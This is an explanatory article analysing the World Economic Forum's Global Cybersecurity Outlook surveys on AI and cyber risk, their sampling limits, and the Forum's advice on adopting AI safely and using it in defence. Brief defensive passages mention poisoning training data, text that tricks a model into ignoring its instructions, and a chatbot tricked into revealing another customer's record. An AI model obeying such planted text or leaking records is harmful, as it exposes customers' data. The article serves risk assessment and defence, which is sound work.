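# The World Economic Forum's Global Cybersecurity Outlook reports on AI and cyber risk

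## Who produces the Outlook and how its survey works

The *Global Cybersecurity Outlook* is a yearly report on cyber risk, published by the World Economic Forum, the Geneva-based organisation that holds the annual Davos meeting, with the consultancy Accenture. The first edition, *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2022*, appeared on 18 January 2022, and four more have followed. Artificial intelligence heads the list of trends in the 2026 edition. Most of the figures come from a survey of chief executives, chief information security officers (CISOs, who are responsible for an organisation's cybersecurity) and other senior people about the threats they face, the state of their defences and the year ahead. Because the Outlook records opinions and does not count attacks, how much weight its findings deserve depends on who answers and how the Forum reaches them.

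### The Forum, its Centre and Accenture

The Forum's Centre for Cybersecurity, announced at Davos on 24 January 2018, produces the Outlook. The launch notice, *To Prevent a Digital Dark Age* (World Economic Forum, 2018), described the Centre as an autonomous organisation under the Forum's auspices, where governments, companies and international organisations would work together against malicious activity online. In November 2018 the Forum named Accenture a founding partner, along with Fortinet, which makes security products, and the Russian bank Sberbank (World Economic Forum, 2018).

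Sberbank is not on the current list. In the 2026 edition, Moschetta, Winslow and colleagues (2026) thank Accenture, the Saudi oil company Aramco, Fortinet, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Salesforce as Centre partners. Four of the six earn money when executives take cyber risk seriously, because Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks sell security products and Accenture and IBM sell security services. The credits do not cover what the partners pay or whether they have a say in the text, but partner staff do contribute to it. People from Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Salesforce took part in the focus groups or community meetings for the 2026 edition. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), the chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, Nikesh Arora, urges readers to "reimagine cybersecurity operations" with AI.

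Accenture has a larger role than the other partners. Its head of security signs the foreword, its staff helped write the questionnaire for at least the first two editions, and the survey for the 2023 edition went to its client contacts, among others. The technology news site The Stack objected to Accenture's prominence as soon as the first edition came out. Forum staff alone led the 2022 and 2023 editions, and one Forum author and one Accenture author led the 2024 edition. Joshi, Moschetta and Winslow (2025), all of the Forum, led the next edition, with two project fellows. The 2026 edition has two lead authors from the Forum and two from Accenture, one of whom, Willem Buys, was a fellow on the 2025 edition. A disclaimer in the reports says that the findings do not necessarily represent the views of the Forum or of all its members and partners.

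### From the summer survey to the January report

The 2026 edition illustrates the yearly cycle. In July 2025 the Centre held a 90-minute workshop on the survey's themes with the Global Future Council on Cybersecurity, a group of experts from universities, government, business and civil society. The survey ran from 25 August to 1 October. A workshop with 21 security executives and a three-day meeting followed in October. The Forum published the report on 12 January 2026, a week before the Davos meeting opened. It launched the 2023 edition slightly later in the cycle, at the Davos meeting on 18 January.

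| Edition | Survey dates | Responses received | Left after screening | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No dates in the appendix | 79 | No screening described | 20 |
| 2023 | No dates in the appendix | 117 | No screening described | 32 |
| 2024 | June to October 2023 | 204 | 199 | 49 (before screening) |
| 2025 | 2 September to 11 October 2024 | 409 | 321 | 57 (before screening) |
| 2026 | 25 August to 1 October 2025 | 873 | 804 | 99 before screening, 92 after |

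These numbers come from the methodology appendices, and the Forum's own summaries sometimes give larger ones. In the foreword to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2022* (2022), Accenture's Kelly Bissell writes that "we surveyed 120 global cyber leaders from 20 countries". According to the appendix, the team consulted 120 leaders in total, including through workshops and interviews, and received only 79 survey responses. The press release for the next edition, the Forum's *Geopolitical Instability Raises Threat of 'Catastrophic Cyberattack in Next Two Years'* (2023), cites surveys, workshops and interviews with "over 300 experts and C-suite executives", but the appendix to the Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2023* (2023) lists 117 survey responses and 151 leaders consulted.

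The 2026 release, which BusinessGhana reprinted as *Cyber Enabled Fraud Is Now One of the Most Pervasive Global Threats*, gives the right total but loosely describes the respondents as "804 global business leaders". The appendix to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) lists 316 CISOs, 105 chief executives (CEOs) and 123 other top executives, such as chief risk officers and chief technology officers, or 544 in all. The remaining 260, almost a third of the sample, held no such post; the survey also went to academics, people in civil society and public-sector security leaders. CISOs alone make up 39% of the total, three times the share of CEOs, so a figure for "all respondents" is weighted towards the views of security specialists.

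The Forum screens respondents using a few demographic questions. In 2022 and 2023 these covered the respondent's industry, country and job title, and the size and revenue of the organisation. From 2024 the Forum used the answers to decide who was qualified. It calls this step normalising the data, but the appendices describe only removing people, not weighting the answers to match a wider population. The Forum removed 5 of 204 respondents in 2024, 88 of 409 in 2025 and 69 of 873 in 2026. It does not publish its criteria, so readers cannot tell why it removed more than a fifth of respondents in 2025 but only 8% in 2026. In 2024 and 2025 everyone who remained had completed the whole survey. The 2026 appendix does not state this, and some of that year's percentages may be based on fewer than the 804 remaining respondents.

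The 2026 questionnaire had 19 questions for everyone and two more for the private sector. In the early editions, according to their appendices, respondents mostly picked from prepared answers, and the answers on offer affect the headline figures. For example, the Forum reported in 2023 that 93% of cyber leaders thought geopolitical instability was likely to cause a catastrophic cyber event within two years. That figure combines two of the three answers shown in the chart: 46% of cyber leaders chose "very likely" and 47% chose "moderately likely".

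The Centre supplements the survey with interviews and focus groups. Its staff held 14 one-to-one interviews for the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2024* and 43 for the 2025 edition. For 2026 they held small focus groups instead, with 52 participants in total. The interviewers ask follow-up questions about the survey's results, which can bring out reasons that a multiple-choice form misses. These discussions are not an independent check on the survey, because the participants come from much the same circles as the respondents. For example, the 2023 team held a workshop to test the validity of the survey results and invited members of the Forum's own leadership communities.

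Results from polls at meetings are easy to mistake for survey results because the two appear side by side and look alike. The 2025 executive summary reports that 71% of cyber leaders believe small organisations can no longer secure themselves adequately. That figure comes from a poll at the Forum's Annual Meeting on Cybersecurity in November 2024, which more than 170 executives attended. The appendix does not give the number who voted.

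The Forum also used generative AI, which produces content such as text, code or images on request, to prepare the 2026 edition. It used custom chatbots to look for blind spots in the draft and identify recurring themes in the interviews and workshops. It also used generative AI to translate the questionnaire into five languages, and people revised the translations. Translation could affect the survey's percentages most directly, because a change in wording can change how people answer. It may also have helped the survey reach more countries, as none of the earlier appendices mentions a translated version.

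### Recruitment and margins of error

The first two appendices describe where respondents came from. In 2022 the survey went to the Forum's Cyber Leadership Community and the Accenture Cybersecurity Forum. In 2023 it went to client contacts of Accenture's account teams and to four Forum groups (its cyber leaders, chief strategy officers, New Champions and Young Global Leaders). The later appendices don't cover recruitment. The 2026 credits list 14 outside bodies as contributors to the survey, including the professional association ISC2, the Cloud Security Alliance and Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority, but don't specify what they did. Such bodies may help by circulating the survey. For the 2027 edition, the International Association of Ports and Harbors published *WEF launches 2027 cybersecurity outlook survey*, which gave readers a link to the form, open until 2 October, and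 listed a target audience ranging from board members to "technology experts".

None of the five appendices gives a response rate or describes random sampling, in which every member of a defined population has a known chance of selection. The usual margin of error assumes a random sample. For a share *p* among *n* people, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is widest when *p* is one half. If these samples were random, that widest margin would be about 5.5 percentage points either way for the 321 respondents of 2025, 3.5 for the 804 of 2026, 10 for the 105 CEOs, and 11 for the 79 people of the first edition. A comparison between years includes the error of both samples, so near 50%, a change from 2025 to 2026 would have to exceed about 6.5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

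Some of the groups are much smaller. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* divides CEOs by their organisation's cyber resilience, its ability to limit the harm a cyber incident does to its main goals. The charts don't show group sizes, but these can be estimated from the percentages. On three questions, every figure for the "highly resilient" group fits a group of 27 people, and every figure for the "insufficiently resilient" group fits a group of 16. The margins of error for a figure of 50% would then be about 19 and 25 percentage points. One gap is still wide enough to stand out, as 52% of the first group had increased their focus on intelligence about state-backed attackers, against 13% of the second. The difference on sharing threat information with business partners, 30% against 38%, could easily be chance. The 2023 edition has a similar case, a regional chart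 in which all the Asia-Pacific figures are multiples of one-eighth, as they would be with eight respondents.

These margins cover only random sampling error. A non-random sample can be further off, and adding more respondents recruited the same way does not fix that. Suppose that 70% of the organisations within reach of the Forum and its partners test their software suppliers, that 40% of all others do, and that the first group makes up a tenth of the total. The true share is then 43%. A survey that recruits only through those networks will come out near 70%, about 27 points too high, and increasing the number of respondents from 300 to 3,000 will only bring the result closer to 70%. The size of this error in the Outlook is unknown. On questions about good practice, the survey probably overstates the true share, since people who belong to a security community and take the time to fill in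 a form about security probably work for better-prepared organisations than the average.

The reports often give a "percentage of organizations", but the respondents are individuals describing their employers, and two people from one company may both have answered. CEOs and CISOs may also know different things about the same firm.

The survey is still fair evidence of what worries senior people in the Forum's wider circle, who decide on budgets. Its sample of 421 CISOs and CEOs is a good number, since such people in large organisations are hard to reach. A large gap between CEOs and CISOs within one edition also deserves attention, though the two groups may have come to the survey through different channels. The survey is weak evidence of how common a practice is among the world's organisations. It is weaker still on how often attackers do something, because many respondents will have learned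 of that from the news or from security vendors.

The 2026 survey closed on 1 October 2025, so its answers do not reflect anything learned about AI attacks after that date. Questions about "the past year" cover roughly the twelve months to September 2025. The executive summary presents some of the answers as changes "over the course of 2025", although the survey closed three months before the year ended.

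## What executives said about AI, from 2022 to 2026

Every edition of the Outlook reports at least one result about AI or automation. In the headline figures, AI appears to have come to dominate executives' thinking, partly because the questions changed and the answers were described loosely. The Forum repeated one question about generative AI almost unchanged for three years, and the answers to it are a better guide to how opinion changed.

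### How much AI matters

In the World Economic Forum's first survey, published in January 2022, 48% of respondents expected automation and machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) to do the most to transform cybersecurity over the next two years. Remote and hybrid work came second with 28%. OpenAI released ChatGPT ten months after publication, so respondents had an older kind of AI in mind.

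In 2023, the World Economic Forum instead reported which emerging technologies would most influence respondents' own cyber-risk strategies. AI came first again, but with only 20%, followed by cloud technology with 19% and identity and access management with 15%. If all 117 respondents answered, one more person chose AI than cloud technology.

In 2024 about half of respondents named generative AI as the biggest influence on cybersecurity in the next two years. The World Economic Forum compared this with the 48% from 2022 and concluded that executives "still feel the same", without mentioning the 20% from 2023. It also split the 2024 answer by industry, from 65% in cybersecurity down to 15% in software and platforms. Some of these groups must be very small. The figures for agriculture, food and beverage, 63% on this question and 38% on another, match five and three respondents out of eight.

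| Edition | What respondents had to name | Period | Choices allowed | Share naming AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Greatest influence on cybersecurity | Two years | Not stated | 48% (automation and machine learning) |
| 2023 | Greatest influence on own cyber-risk strategy | Two years | Not stated | 20% (AI and machine learning) |
| 2024 | Greatest effect on cybersecurity | Two years | Not stated | About half (generative AI) |
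| 2025 | Greatest effect on cybersecurity | 12 months | Apparently one | 66% (AI and machine learning) |
| 2026 | Greatest effect on cybersecurity | 12 months | Up to three | 94% (AI and machine learning) |

The rise from 66% to 94% is not a direct comparison, because the Forum changed how respondents could answer. The shares in the 2025 chart add up to 101%, which suggests that each person picked one answer and the Forum rounded the results. In 2026 respondents could pick up to three technologies, and the shares add up to 250%, an average of 2.5 choices per person. Every technology on both lists gained. Cloud rose from 11% to 61%, quantum technologies from 4% to 37%, and decentralised technologies such as blockchain from 3% to 20%.

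A respondent who ranked cloud first and AI second would have counted toward AI's share in 2026, when the survey allowed three choices, but not in 2025, when it allowed one. With three choices in 2025, AI's share could have been anywhere from 66% to 100%, so the two results are compatible with a large rise, no change or a small fall. The 94% shows that hardly anyone left AI out of their top three. The World Economic Forum writes that 94% expect AI to be "the most significant driver of change in cybersecurity", but the 2026 survey gave respondents no way to say which of their three choices was most significant.

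In both years the answer explicitly covered AI-driven detection and response as well as malicious use, so respondents who expected AI to improve defences would also have chosen it. The two figures therefore don't measure fear of AI, but the World Economic Forum headed the 2025 chart "Cybersecurity vulnerabilities anticipated in 2025" and treated the 66% as recognition of AI-driven risks.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain

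The 2024 survey asked whether generative AI would give attackers or defenders the overall advantage in the next two years. Of the respondents, 55.9% chose attackers, 8.9% chose defenders, and 35.1% expected the balance to stay the same. The World Economic Forum's press release, *Widening Disparities and Growing Threats Cloud Global Cybersecurity Outlook for 2024* (2024), reported that fewer than one in ten expected defenders to gain the advantage. This is correct but easy to misread, because more than a third expected neither side to gain it.

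The three percentages require at least 202 respondents (113, 71 and 18), but the appendix lists only 199 qualified respondents. The discrepancy is too small to affect the result, but it suggests the Forum did not calculate every chart from the same final list.

Respondents mostly expected AI to strengthen familiar attacks. Kris Burkhardt, Accenture's security chief, told the World Economic Forum that attack methods seemed the same but "tend to be amplified". Of 120 leaders at the Forum's cybersecurity meeting in November 2023, 73% said boards should give priority to security fundamentals and existing gaps over the risks of emerging technology.

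The two-year forecast period ended in autumn 2025, about when the Forum was collecting answers for the 2026 edition, but the AI chapters of the 2025 and 2026 editions contain no new result for the question. The 2024 answers reflect opinion in the first year after ChatGPT's release and cannot show whether executives have since become more or less hopeful about defence.

### What worries executives about generative AI

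The best comparison over time comes from a question about which cybersecurity issue related to generative AI concerned respondents most. One of the answers was "adversarial capabilities", the survey's phrase for what AI lets attackers do better, such as phishing (tricking people with fake messages), writing malware and making deepfakes. Another was data leaks, meaning the exposure of personal data through generative AI. The World Economic Forum published all three years together in 2026:

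| Greatest concern | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial capabilities | 46% | 47% | 29% |
| Data leaks | 21% | 22% | 34% |
| Technical security of the AI systems | 9% | 5% | 13% |
| More complex security governance | 9% | 13% | 12% |
| Software supply chain and code | 8% | 6% | 7% |
| Intellectual property and liability | 8% | 4% | 4% |

A few of the older figures differ by a point from those first published; the 2024 edition, for example, put data leaks at 20%. The question's wording and its six answers stayed almost the same, and each year's shares add up to roughly 100%, so respondents seem to have picked one answer each year. The problems with the 66% and 94% figures don't apply here.

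Executives' opinions hardly changed between 2024 and 2025. In 2026, the share citing adversarial capabilities fell by 18 points and the share citing data leaks rose by 12, both much larger changes than chance would explain in random samples of these sizes. Concern about the technical security of AI systems also rose, bringing the combined share for data leaks and technical security from 27% to 47%. This suggests that executives are increasingly worried about the AI their own organisations use.

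The sample also grew, from 321 people to 804. If the 2026 sample had consisted of the previous year's 321 people, with unchanged opinions, and 483 newcomers, only 17% of the newcomers could have chosen adversarial capabilities, given that its overall share fell from 47% to 29%. That would be a very large difference between two groups of executives and security specialists. A change in the number of CEOs cannot explain much of the shift either, because CEOs in 2026 answered much like everyone else (30% for data leaks and 28% for adversarial capabilities). Opinion therefore probably did change, though it is uncertain by how much.

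A change in people's top concern does not mean that they worry less about attackers. A respondent could fear AI-written phishing more than they did a year earlier and still choose data leaks. In the same 2026 survey, 77% thought cyber-enabled fraud and phishing had increased.

The Forum reads more into the answers than they contain. It says attention is turning towards the exposure of sensitive data through "generative and agentic systems", but the question did not mention AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. When discussing the CEOs' answers, it refers to the exposure of proprietary data, such as trade secrets, but the answer on the form referred to personal data. Respondents may well have had proprietary data in mind, but the survey results don't show whether they did.

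In 2025, when adversarial capabilities were still the top concern, the World Economic Forum linked that concern to a rise in phishing and other social engineering, in which attackers manipulate people into helping them. It reported that 42% of organisations had suffered a successful social engineering attack in the past year. That figure covers only one year, so it cannot show a rise, and the Forum did not report how many of the attacks involved AI.

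### The "fastest-growing" risk

In the World Economic Forum's 2026 survey, 87% of respondents said the risk from "AI vulnerabilities", meaning security weaknesses connected with AI systems, had increased in the past year. This was the largest share for any of the seven risks listed, followed by cyber-enabled fraud (77%), supply chain disruption (65%), the exploitation of software vulnerabilities (58%) and ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays (54%). The Forum wrote that 87% of respondents had identified AI-related vulnerabilities as "the fastest-growing cyber risk", but the survey asked only whether each risk had increased, decreased or stayed the same.

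These percentages measure the share of respondents who think a risk has grown, not how much it has grown. If nine in ten think one risk has grown slightly and seven in ten think another has doubled, the first ranks higher. AI vulnerabilities would probably rank high on such a question anyway, because many organisations had only recently begun to use generative AI, and each new system brings new weaknesses.

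In the survey, 87% of respondents thought AI vulnerabilities had increased, a larger share than for any other risk on the list. The Forum also writes in the executive summary that these vulnerabilities are accelerating "at an unprecedented pace". The survey doesn't support that either, because showing acceleration takes at least two measurements of growth and the Forum cites only one.

### Chief executives and security chiefs

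In the 2026 survey, the cyber risks that most concerned CEOs for their own organisations were cyber-enabled fraud and phishing, followed by AI vulnerabilities and then the exploitation of software vulnerabilities. CISOs did not rank AI vulnerabilities in their top three, which were, in order, ransomware, supply chain disruption and the exploitation of software vulnerabilities.

CEOs ranked AI vulnerabilities second, which the World Economic Forum presents as a shift since 2025, when their top three concerns were ransomware, fraud and supply chain disruption. But the 2025 survey did not offer AI vulnerabilities as an answer, so the rankings cannot show whether CEOs have become more worried about AI. The 2025 list also left out the exploitation of software vulnerabilities.

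The 2026 contrast between CEOs and CISOs is better evidence, since both groups answered the same question at the same time. The Forum suggests that CEOs are preparing for new threats while CISOs concentrate on keeping operations running. Alternatively, CISOs, who deal with incidents directly, may see more damage from ransomware and suppliers than from AI systems, while CEOs hear about AI from many other sources. The tables give only ranks, so the gap between second and fourth place could be many votes or only a few.

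That uncertainty is greater still for a second contrast. CEOs who rated their organisations as highly resilient put AI vulnerabilities first, while those who rated them as insufficiently resilient put them fourth, behind fraud, ransomware and software vulnerabilities. The Forum concludes that resilient organisations are more attuned to the risks of advanced technology. These are the two small groups mentioned earlier, and the percentages in three other charts show where the estimates of 27 and 16 people come from:

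| Group | Published percentages, with the number of people each would represent |
|---|---|
| Highly resilient, if 27 CEOs | 15% (4), 19% (5), 30% (8), 41% (11), 44% (12), 48% (13), 52% (14), 56% (15), 59% (16), 70% (19), 78% (21) |
| Insufficiently resilient, if 16 CEOs | 6% (1), 13% (2), 19% (3), 25% (4), 31% (5), 38% (6), 56% (9), 63% (10) |

For example, 14 out of 27 is 51.9%, which rounds to 52%, and 5 out of 16 is 31.3%, which rounds to 31%. No smaller groups fit all the figures. The next sizes that fit are 54 and 32, but every count would then have to be double the one in the table, and therefore even, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence. The sizes of 27 and 16 are still inferred from rounded percentages.

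If the inference is right, one or two people changing their answers could reorder the less resilient group's list. Even a reliable difference would have more than one possible explanation. Organisations with strong defences may use more AI and so have more AI systems to worry about. Organisations with weak defences have more basic problems, and 63% of CEOs in the less resilient group named a lack of funds as a main obstacle to resilience.

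### Checking AI tools before use

The share of respondents whose organisations have a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37% in the 2025 edition to 64% in 2026. The World Economic Forum describes this as a near doubling, although the increase is about three-quarters. The rise is too large to be chance, and the wording of the main question did not change. It could reflect a change in practice, or changes in who responded and which answers they could choose.

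Larger organisations were much more likely to have such a process in 2025. The share was 31% among small organisations, 46% among medium-sized ones and 59% among large ones. The World Economic Forum cited the 69% of small organisations without one to say that small organisations "lack adequate safeguards", which is a broader claim than the question supports. In the 2024 data, the Forum defined small organisations as those with annual revenue below $250 million and large ones as those with more than $5.5 billion.

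Small organisations must have made up most of the 2025 sample, roughly 60% to 80% of it, because the overall figure of 37% is so close to theirs. A sample with more large organisations would have produced a higher figure without any change in behaviour. At the 2025 rates, equal numbers of small, medium and large organisations would give about 45%, and a sample of only large organisations would give 59%, still five points short of 64%. A change in the mix of sizes could therefore explain part of the rise, perhaps a large part, but not all of it. Other differences, such as more respondents from well-prepared organisations of every size, could also have raised the figure.

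The answer options may matter as much. The 2025 results show only yes and no. In 2026, 40% of respondents chose periodic reviews, 24% a single review, 29% no process and 7% "I don't know" (the Forum combined the last two for its comparison with 2025). A respondent whose organisation reviewed an AI tool only once might have answered no in 2025, but in 2026 one of the "yes" options described that practice exactly. If most such respondents would have answered no in 2025, the right comparison is between 37% in 2025 and a little over 40% in 2026.

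More organisations probably checked their AI tools in 2025 than in 2024, since more had such tools and the risks had become better known, but the survey does not show that the practice spread by 27 points. The Forum also calls the 40% with periodic reviews "a clear sign of progress", but there is no earlier figure to compare it with. The 29% who reported no process may be the more useful number, particularly if the sample leans towards well-prepared organisations.

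### AI in defence

In 2026, 77% of respondents said their organisations had adopted AI-enabled tools for cybersecurity. They could name up to three uses. Detecting phishing and other email threats came first (52%), followed by detecting and responding to intrusions or anomalies (46%), automating security operations (43%), analysing users' behaviour to find insider threats (40%), and threat intelligence and risk prioritisation (39%). Automation ranks third in the World Economic Forum's chart but is missing from the list of main uses in the text.

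The percentages for the uses probably refer only to organisations that have adopted AI. They add up to 228%, including 8% for other purposes, so adopters would have named an average of 2.28 uses each. If the percentages referred to all respondents, the 77% with AI tools would have named an average of 2.96 uses each, which is less believable because almost all of them would have had to use all three choices. If the percentages do refer only to adopters, about 40% of all respondents' organisations use AI against phishing, and about 35% use it to deal with intrusions.

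The term "AI-enabled tools" is broad. Email filters used machine learning long before generative AI, so a company with such a filter could truthfully answer yes. The 77% therefore does not measure how many organisations use chatbots or AI agents in their defences. The figure is consistent with the pessimism of 2024, because an organisation may adopt AI to keep up with attackers without expecting to get ahead of them.

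Uses varied by industry. Among adopters, 80% in materials and infrastructure used AI against phishing, 69% in energy used it to detect intrusions and anomalies, and 59% in manufacturing, supply chains and transport used it to automate security operations. The Forum attributes these differences to each industry's risks and ways of working, but it is hard to tell how much of the variation is due to chance without the number of respondents in each industry. Companies with higher revenue reported more use of AI in defence, while smaller companies, governments and non-governmental organisations tended to report less.

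Respondents could choose any number of obstacles. The most common was insufficient knowledge or skills (54%), followed by the need for a person to validate the AI's responses (41%) and uncertainty about risk (39%). Roughly a third each chose a lack of funds and an unclear business case. The Forum interprets the results as a sign that trust is still a barrier. The answers about risk and perhaps human validation support that, but the most common answer was about knowledge or skills.

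## The Forum's advice on adopting AI safely and using it for defence

Alongside the Outlook, the Forum's Centre for Cybersecurity has published two papers of advice for executives. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2025) is about adopting AI without taking on more cyber risk than an organisation can accept. *Empowering Defenders* (2026) is about using AI to protect an organisation's systems. Both draw on workshops, interviews and earlier research, and neither contains a new survey.

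### Three effects of AI

The Forum wrote the 2025 paper with the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) at the University of Oxford, which supplied three of the five lead authors. According to the centre's project page, *AI and Cyber*, organisations that work with the Forum asked in 2023 for a closer look at the security of AI.

The World Economic Forum describes three effects of AI on cybersecurity:

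- More potent attacks. Criminals use AI to write convincing messages, gather information about targets and look for unknown flaws in software. The Forum cites a 2024 study in which automating phishing with a language model cut its cost by more than 95% with no loss of success.
- Better defensive tools. Security teams use AI to prevent attacks, detect them more accurately and respond faster.
- A wider attack surface, meaning more points at which an attacker could try to enter or misuse an organisation's systems. An attacker might corrupt the data that a model learns from, for example, or type in text that tricks it into ignoring its instructions.

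The rest of the paper covers the wider attack surface. The effects overlap in practice, because a company that buys an AI tool to detect intruders also gives them another system to attack.

### Six questions for leaders

The Forum wants business leaders to set the limits within which other people decide on AI projects. It gives them six questions:

1. Has the organisation set its tolerance for risk from AI, and do the people responsible for risks understand it?
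2. Do they weigh risks against rewards when they consider a new project?
3. Is there an effective process for governing and tracking AI projects?
4. Does the organisation understand its own vulnerabilities and the cyber risks that AI brings?
5. Is it clear who needs to help assess and reduce those risks?
6. Do assurance checks confirm that each use of AI complies with the law and the organisation's own policies?

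The question about tracking matters because experiments can slip into daily operations without a proper risk assessment, and AI can arrive unnoticed in an update to software that a company already uses. The Forum therefore recommends an inventory of AI applications. It also recommends involving front-line business teams and legal, risk, audit, communications and technology staff, because security specialists alone cannot judge what a failure would do to the business.

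Most of the six questions are about whether a process or an understanding exists. A company with poor assessments could honestly answer yes to all of them and still run an unsafe system.

### Weighing risk against reward in seven steps

The World Economic Forum sets out a procedure for the senior managers responsible for particular risks. They first consider whether the organisation builds or buys AI, how much the AI does without human oversight, what business the organisation is in, where it operates and who might attack it. They then identify the benefits they expect, such as higher productivity or new products. The Forum concedes that the benefits of AI are often too unclear to compare accurately with the risks.

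Next, they look for vulnerabilities (step 3). The Forum divides an AI system into its inputs, training, model, outputs and supporting parts, such as data storage and connections to other software. For each part, managers consider whether an attack could expose data, alter it or make it unavailable. They also consider whether people could explain the AI's output and trace how it was produced, since incidents are harder to investigate otherwise.

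Managers then trace the possible damage from the technical failure to the business and its customers (step 4). One tool for this is a harm-propagation tree, in which they write down an initial event, everything it could cause, and everything those results could cause in turn. The Forum's example starts with an interruption to business and branches into the costs of lawyers, forensic specialists, system restoration and fines.

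After choosing controls (step 5), leaders compare the remaining risk with the rewards and accept or refuse it (step 6). The managers repeat the process as threats and technology change (step 7). The Forum recommends controls of three kinds:

| Kind of control | Examples |
|---|---|
| Ordinary security, which comes first | Fixing known flaws, dividing up networks to contain an intruder, requiring more than a password to log in, checking suppliers, training staff |
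| Existing controls to adapt for AI | Listing AI systems and the databases they use, planning how to return to an earlier version of a model, deciding when to switch the AI off |
| New controls to develop | Protecting training data, curating prompts, verifying outputs, monitoring the AI for signs of manipulation, testing it with simulated attacks |

The Forum gives the least detail on the new controls, where AI differs most from other software, with only a few lines on each. For instance, it writes that prompts "need to be curated" against manipulation but doesn't explain how. It also notes that people still do most of the checking of outputs.

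### An illustration: a chatbot and customer records

In an invented example, a retailer is deciding whether to connect its chatbot, which answers general questions, to customer records so that it can look up orders and change delivery addresses.

| Step | What the retailer finds | How far the procedure settles the matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Circumstances | Anyone can type to the chatbot, and it would act without a person checking | Clear: more autonomy means more risk |
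| 2. Rewards | Shorter waits and fewer calls to staff | The retailer must estimate the value |
| 3. Vulnerabilities | A user might trick the chatbot into revealing another customer's record | Mostly clear: the Forum lists the weak points to check |
| 4. Damage | A leak could lead to fines, legal costs and lost customers | The tree shows possible harms but not their likelihood |
| 5. Controls | Access only to the logged-in customer's record, staff approval for address changes, monitoring, simulated attacks | The types of control are clear, but not how much is enough |
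| 6. Decision | Some risk of a leak remains | Leaders must decide whether to accept it |
| 7. Repetition | A new model or wider access would change the risk | Clear that the retailer must reassess, but not how often |

The procedure rules out connecting the chatbot before considering security. The retailer would have to map the database, restrict access, test the system and plan for a failure, then judge for itself whether to go ahead. If leaders do not accept the remaining risk at step 6, the Forum tells them to add controls. It does not mention dropping the project at that point, although some projects may not be worth the cost of making them safe.

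The paper offers no way to measure risk, such as a scoring scale, a method for estimating probabilities or a threshold for stopping. Two retailers with the same chatbot could follow all seven steps and reach opposite decisions. That is reasonable if one can tolerate more risk than the other, but one of them may have misjudged the chance of a leak, and the procedure would not reveal the mistake.

A rough calculation can still help. Suppose the connection would save $300,000 a year and a leak of the whole database would cost $6 million. On average, the connection is worthwhile only if the chance of such a leak is below 5% a year (300,000 ÷ 6,000,000), and the retailer cannot reliably know whether it is. Now suppose the retailer restricts the chatbot to the logged-in customer's record, so that a typical leak would cost $60,000. It would take more than five leaks a year to outweigh the saving.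 The restriction makes the decision depend much less on a probability that nobody knows, which is a good argument for the Forum's advice to limit the damage any one failure can do. The calculation does not account for risk tolerance, however, and a $6 million loss might bankrupt a small retailer.

### Where companies use AI in defence

The 2026 paper turns from the risks of AI to its use by defenders. The Forum published it on 4 May 2026 with the consultancy KPMG, which supplied four of the seven lead authors. It held workshops with 105 people from 84 organisations and collected 20 case studies from its partners. The World Economic Forum arranges the cases by the six functions in a widely used framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology:

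| Function | Examples of what AI does | Cases in that part of the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Checks compliance and reviews security designs | 1 |
| Identify | Analyses information about attackers and tests websites for weaknesses | 5 |
| Protect | Finds and fixes flaws in code | 3 |
| Detect | Spots phishing, malware and unusual behaviour | 7 |
| Respond | Summarises incidents and helps contain them | 4 |
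| Recover | Could draft and test recovery plans | 0 |

The Forum acknowledges that AI for recovery is still mostly conceptual.

Accenture reported one of the largest gains in speed. Its Agent Oliver checks the company's own websites for problems such as a missing second login step. According to Accenture, the tool has covered more than 100,000 sites and cut the time for each from about 15 minutes to under one. One round of checks at the old rate would have taken about 25,000 hours, or 14 years of full-time work for one person, so the main benefit may be that Accenture now makes checks it would otherwise have skipped. The company does not report how many flaws the tool found or missed.

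IBM reported that its ATOM system handles about 95% of daily investigations in the security service it runs for clients, and that investigation time fell by 37%. It also reported saving more than 850 analyst hours a month, roughly the work of five full-time people, which is modest for a global service. The Malaysian oil company PETRONAS added AI to its security analysts' everyday tools and reported that the time to respond to and resolve incidents fell by 30–40% within three months.

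All 20 cases are success stories that the organisations submitted themselves, and the Forum does not describe any independent check of the figures. Some of the organisations, including IBM, sell security services or products. The cases illustrate what companies are trying but cannot show how often such projects succeed. The before-and-after figures lack a comparison group, so other changes, such as new staff or simpler incidents, could explain part of the improvement.

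Many of the figures measure speed or labour, but a faster investigation doesn't help if it reaches the wrong conclusion. Accuracy figures can also mislead. Aramco reported "a 99% accuracy rate" for its AI defences, but if one event in a thousand were an attack, a system that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time. To judge Aramco's system, a reader would need to know how many attacks it misses and how many false alarms it raises. Google gave a more concrete result, reporting that its CodeMender agent has patched more than 100 critical security issues, with human researchers reviewing each patch before submission.

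### Conditions for success and limits on AI agents

The World Economic Forum sets four conditions for using AI in defence. An organisation should tie the project to a business goal, check that it is ready, run a pilot and expand only what works. Before starting, security chiefs should ask whether ordinary automation would do the job more cheaply and with less risk. Readiness covers data, infrastructure, skills, governance and working processes, because adding AI to a disorderly process can hide the disorder. A pilot needs criteria for success and a point at which managers can stop it. After the pilot, staff must monitor the model's performance, which can decline as conditions change.

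The Forum also warns that heavy reliance on AI can weaken the skills people need when it fails. It recommends simulating AI failures and making sure security work can continue without AI. The advice is sensible, but the case studies do not test it because they include no failed projects to compare with the successful ones.

The Forum describes four levels of autonomy for AI agents. At the lowest, AI summarises security alerts and people decide what to do. At the second, it recommends isolating a malicious file and waits for approval. At the third, it blocks a suspicious internet address by itself, but staff can reverse the decision. At the highest, it acts without anyone watching in real time, for example to stop a flood of traffic meant to knock a service offline. Audits or a supervising AI agent provide the oversight at this level.

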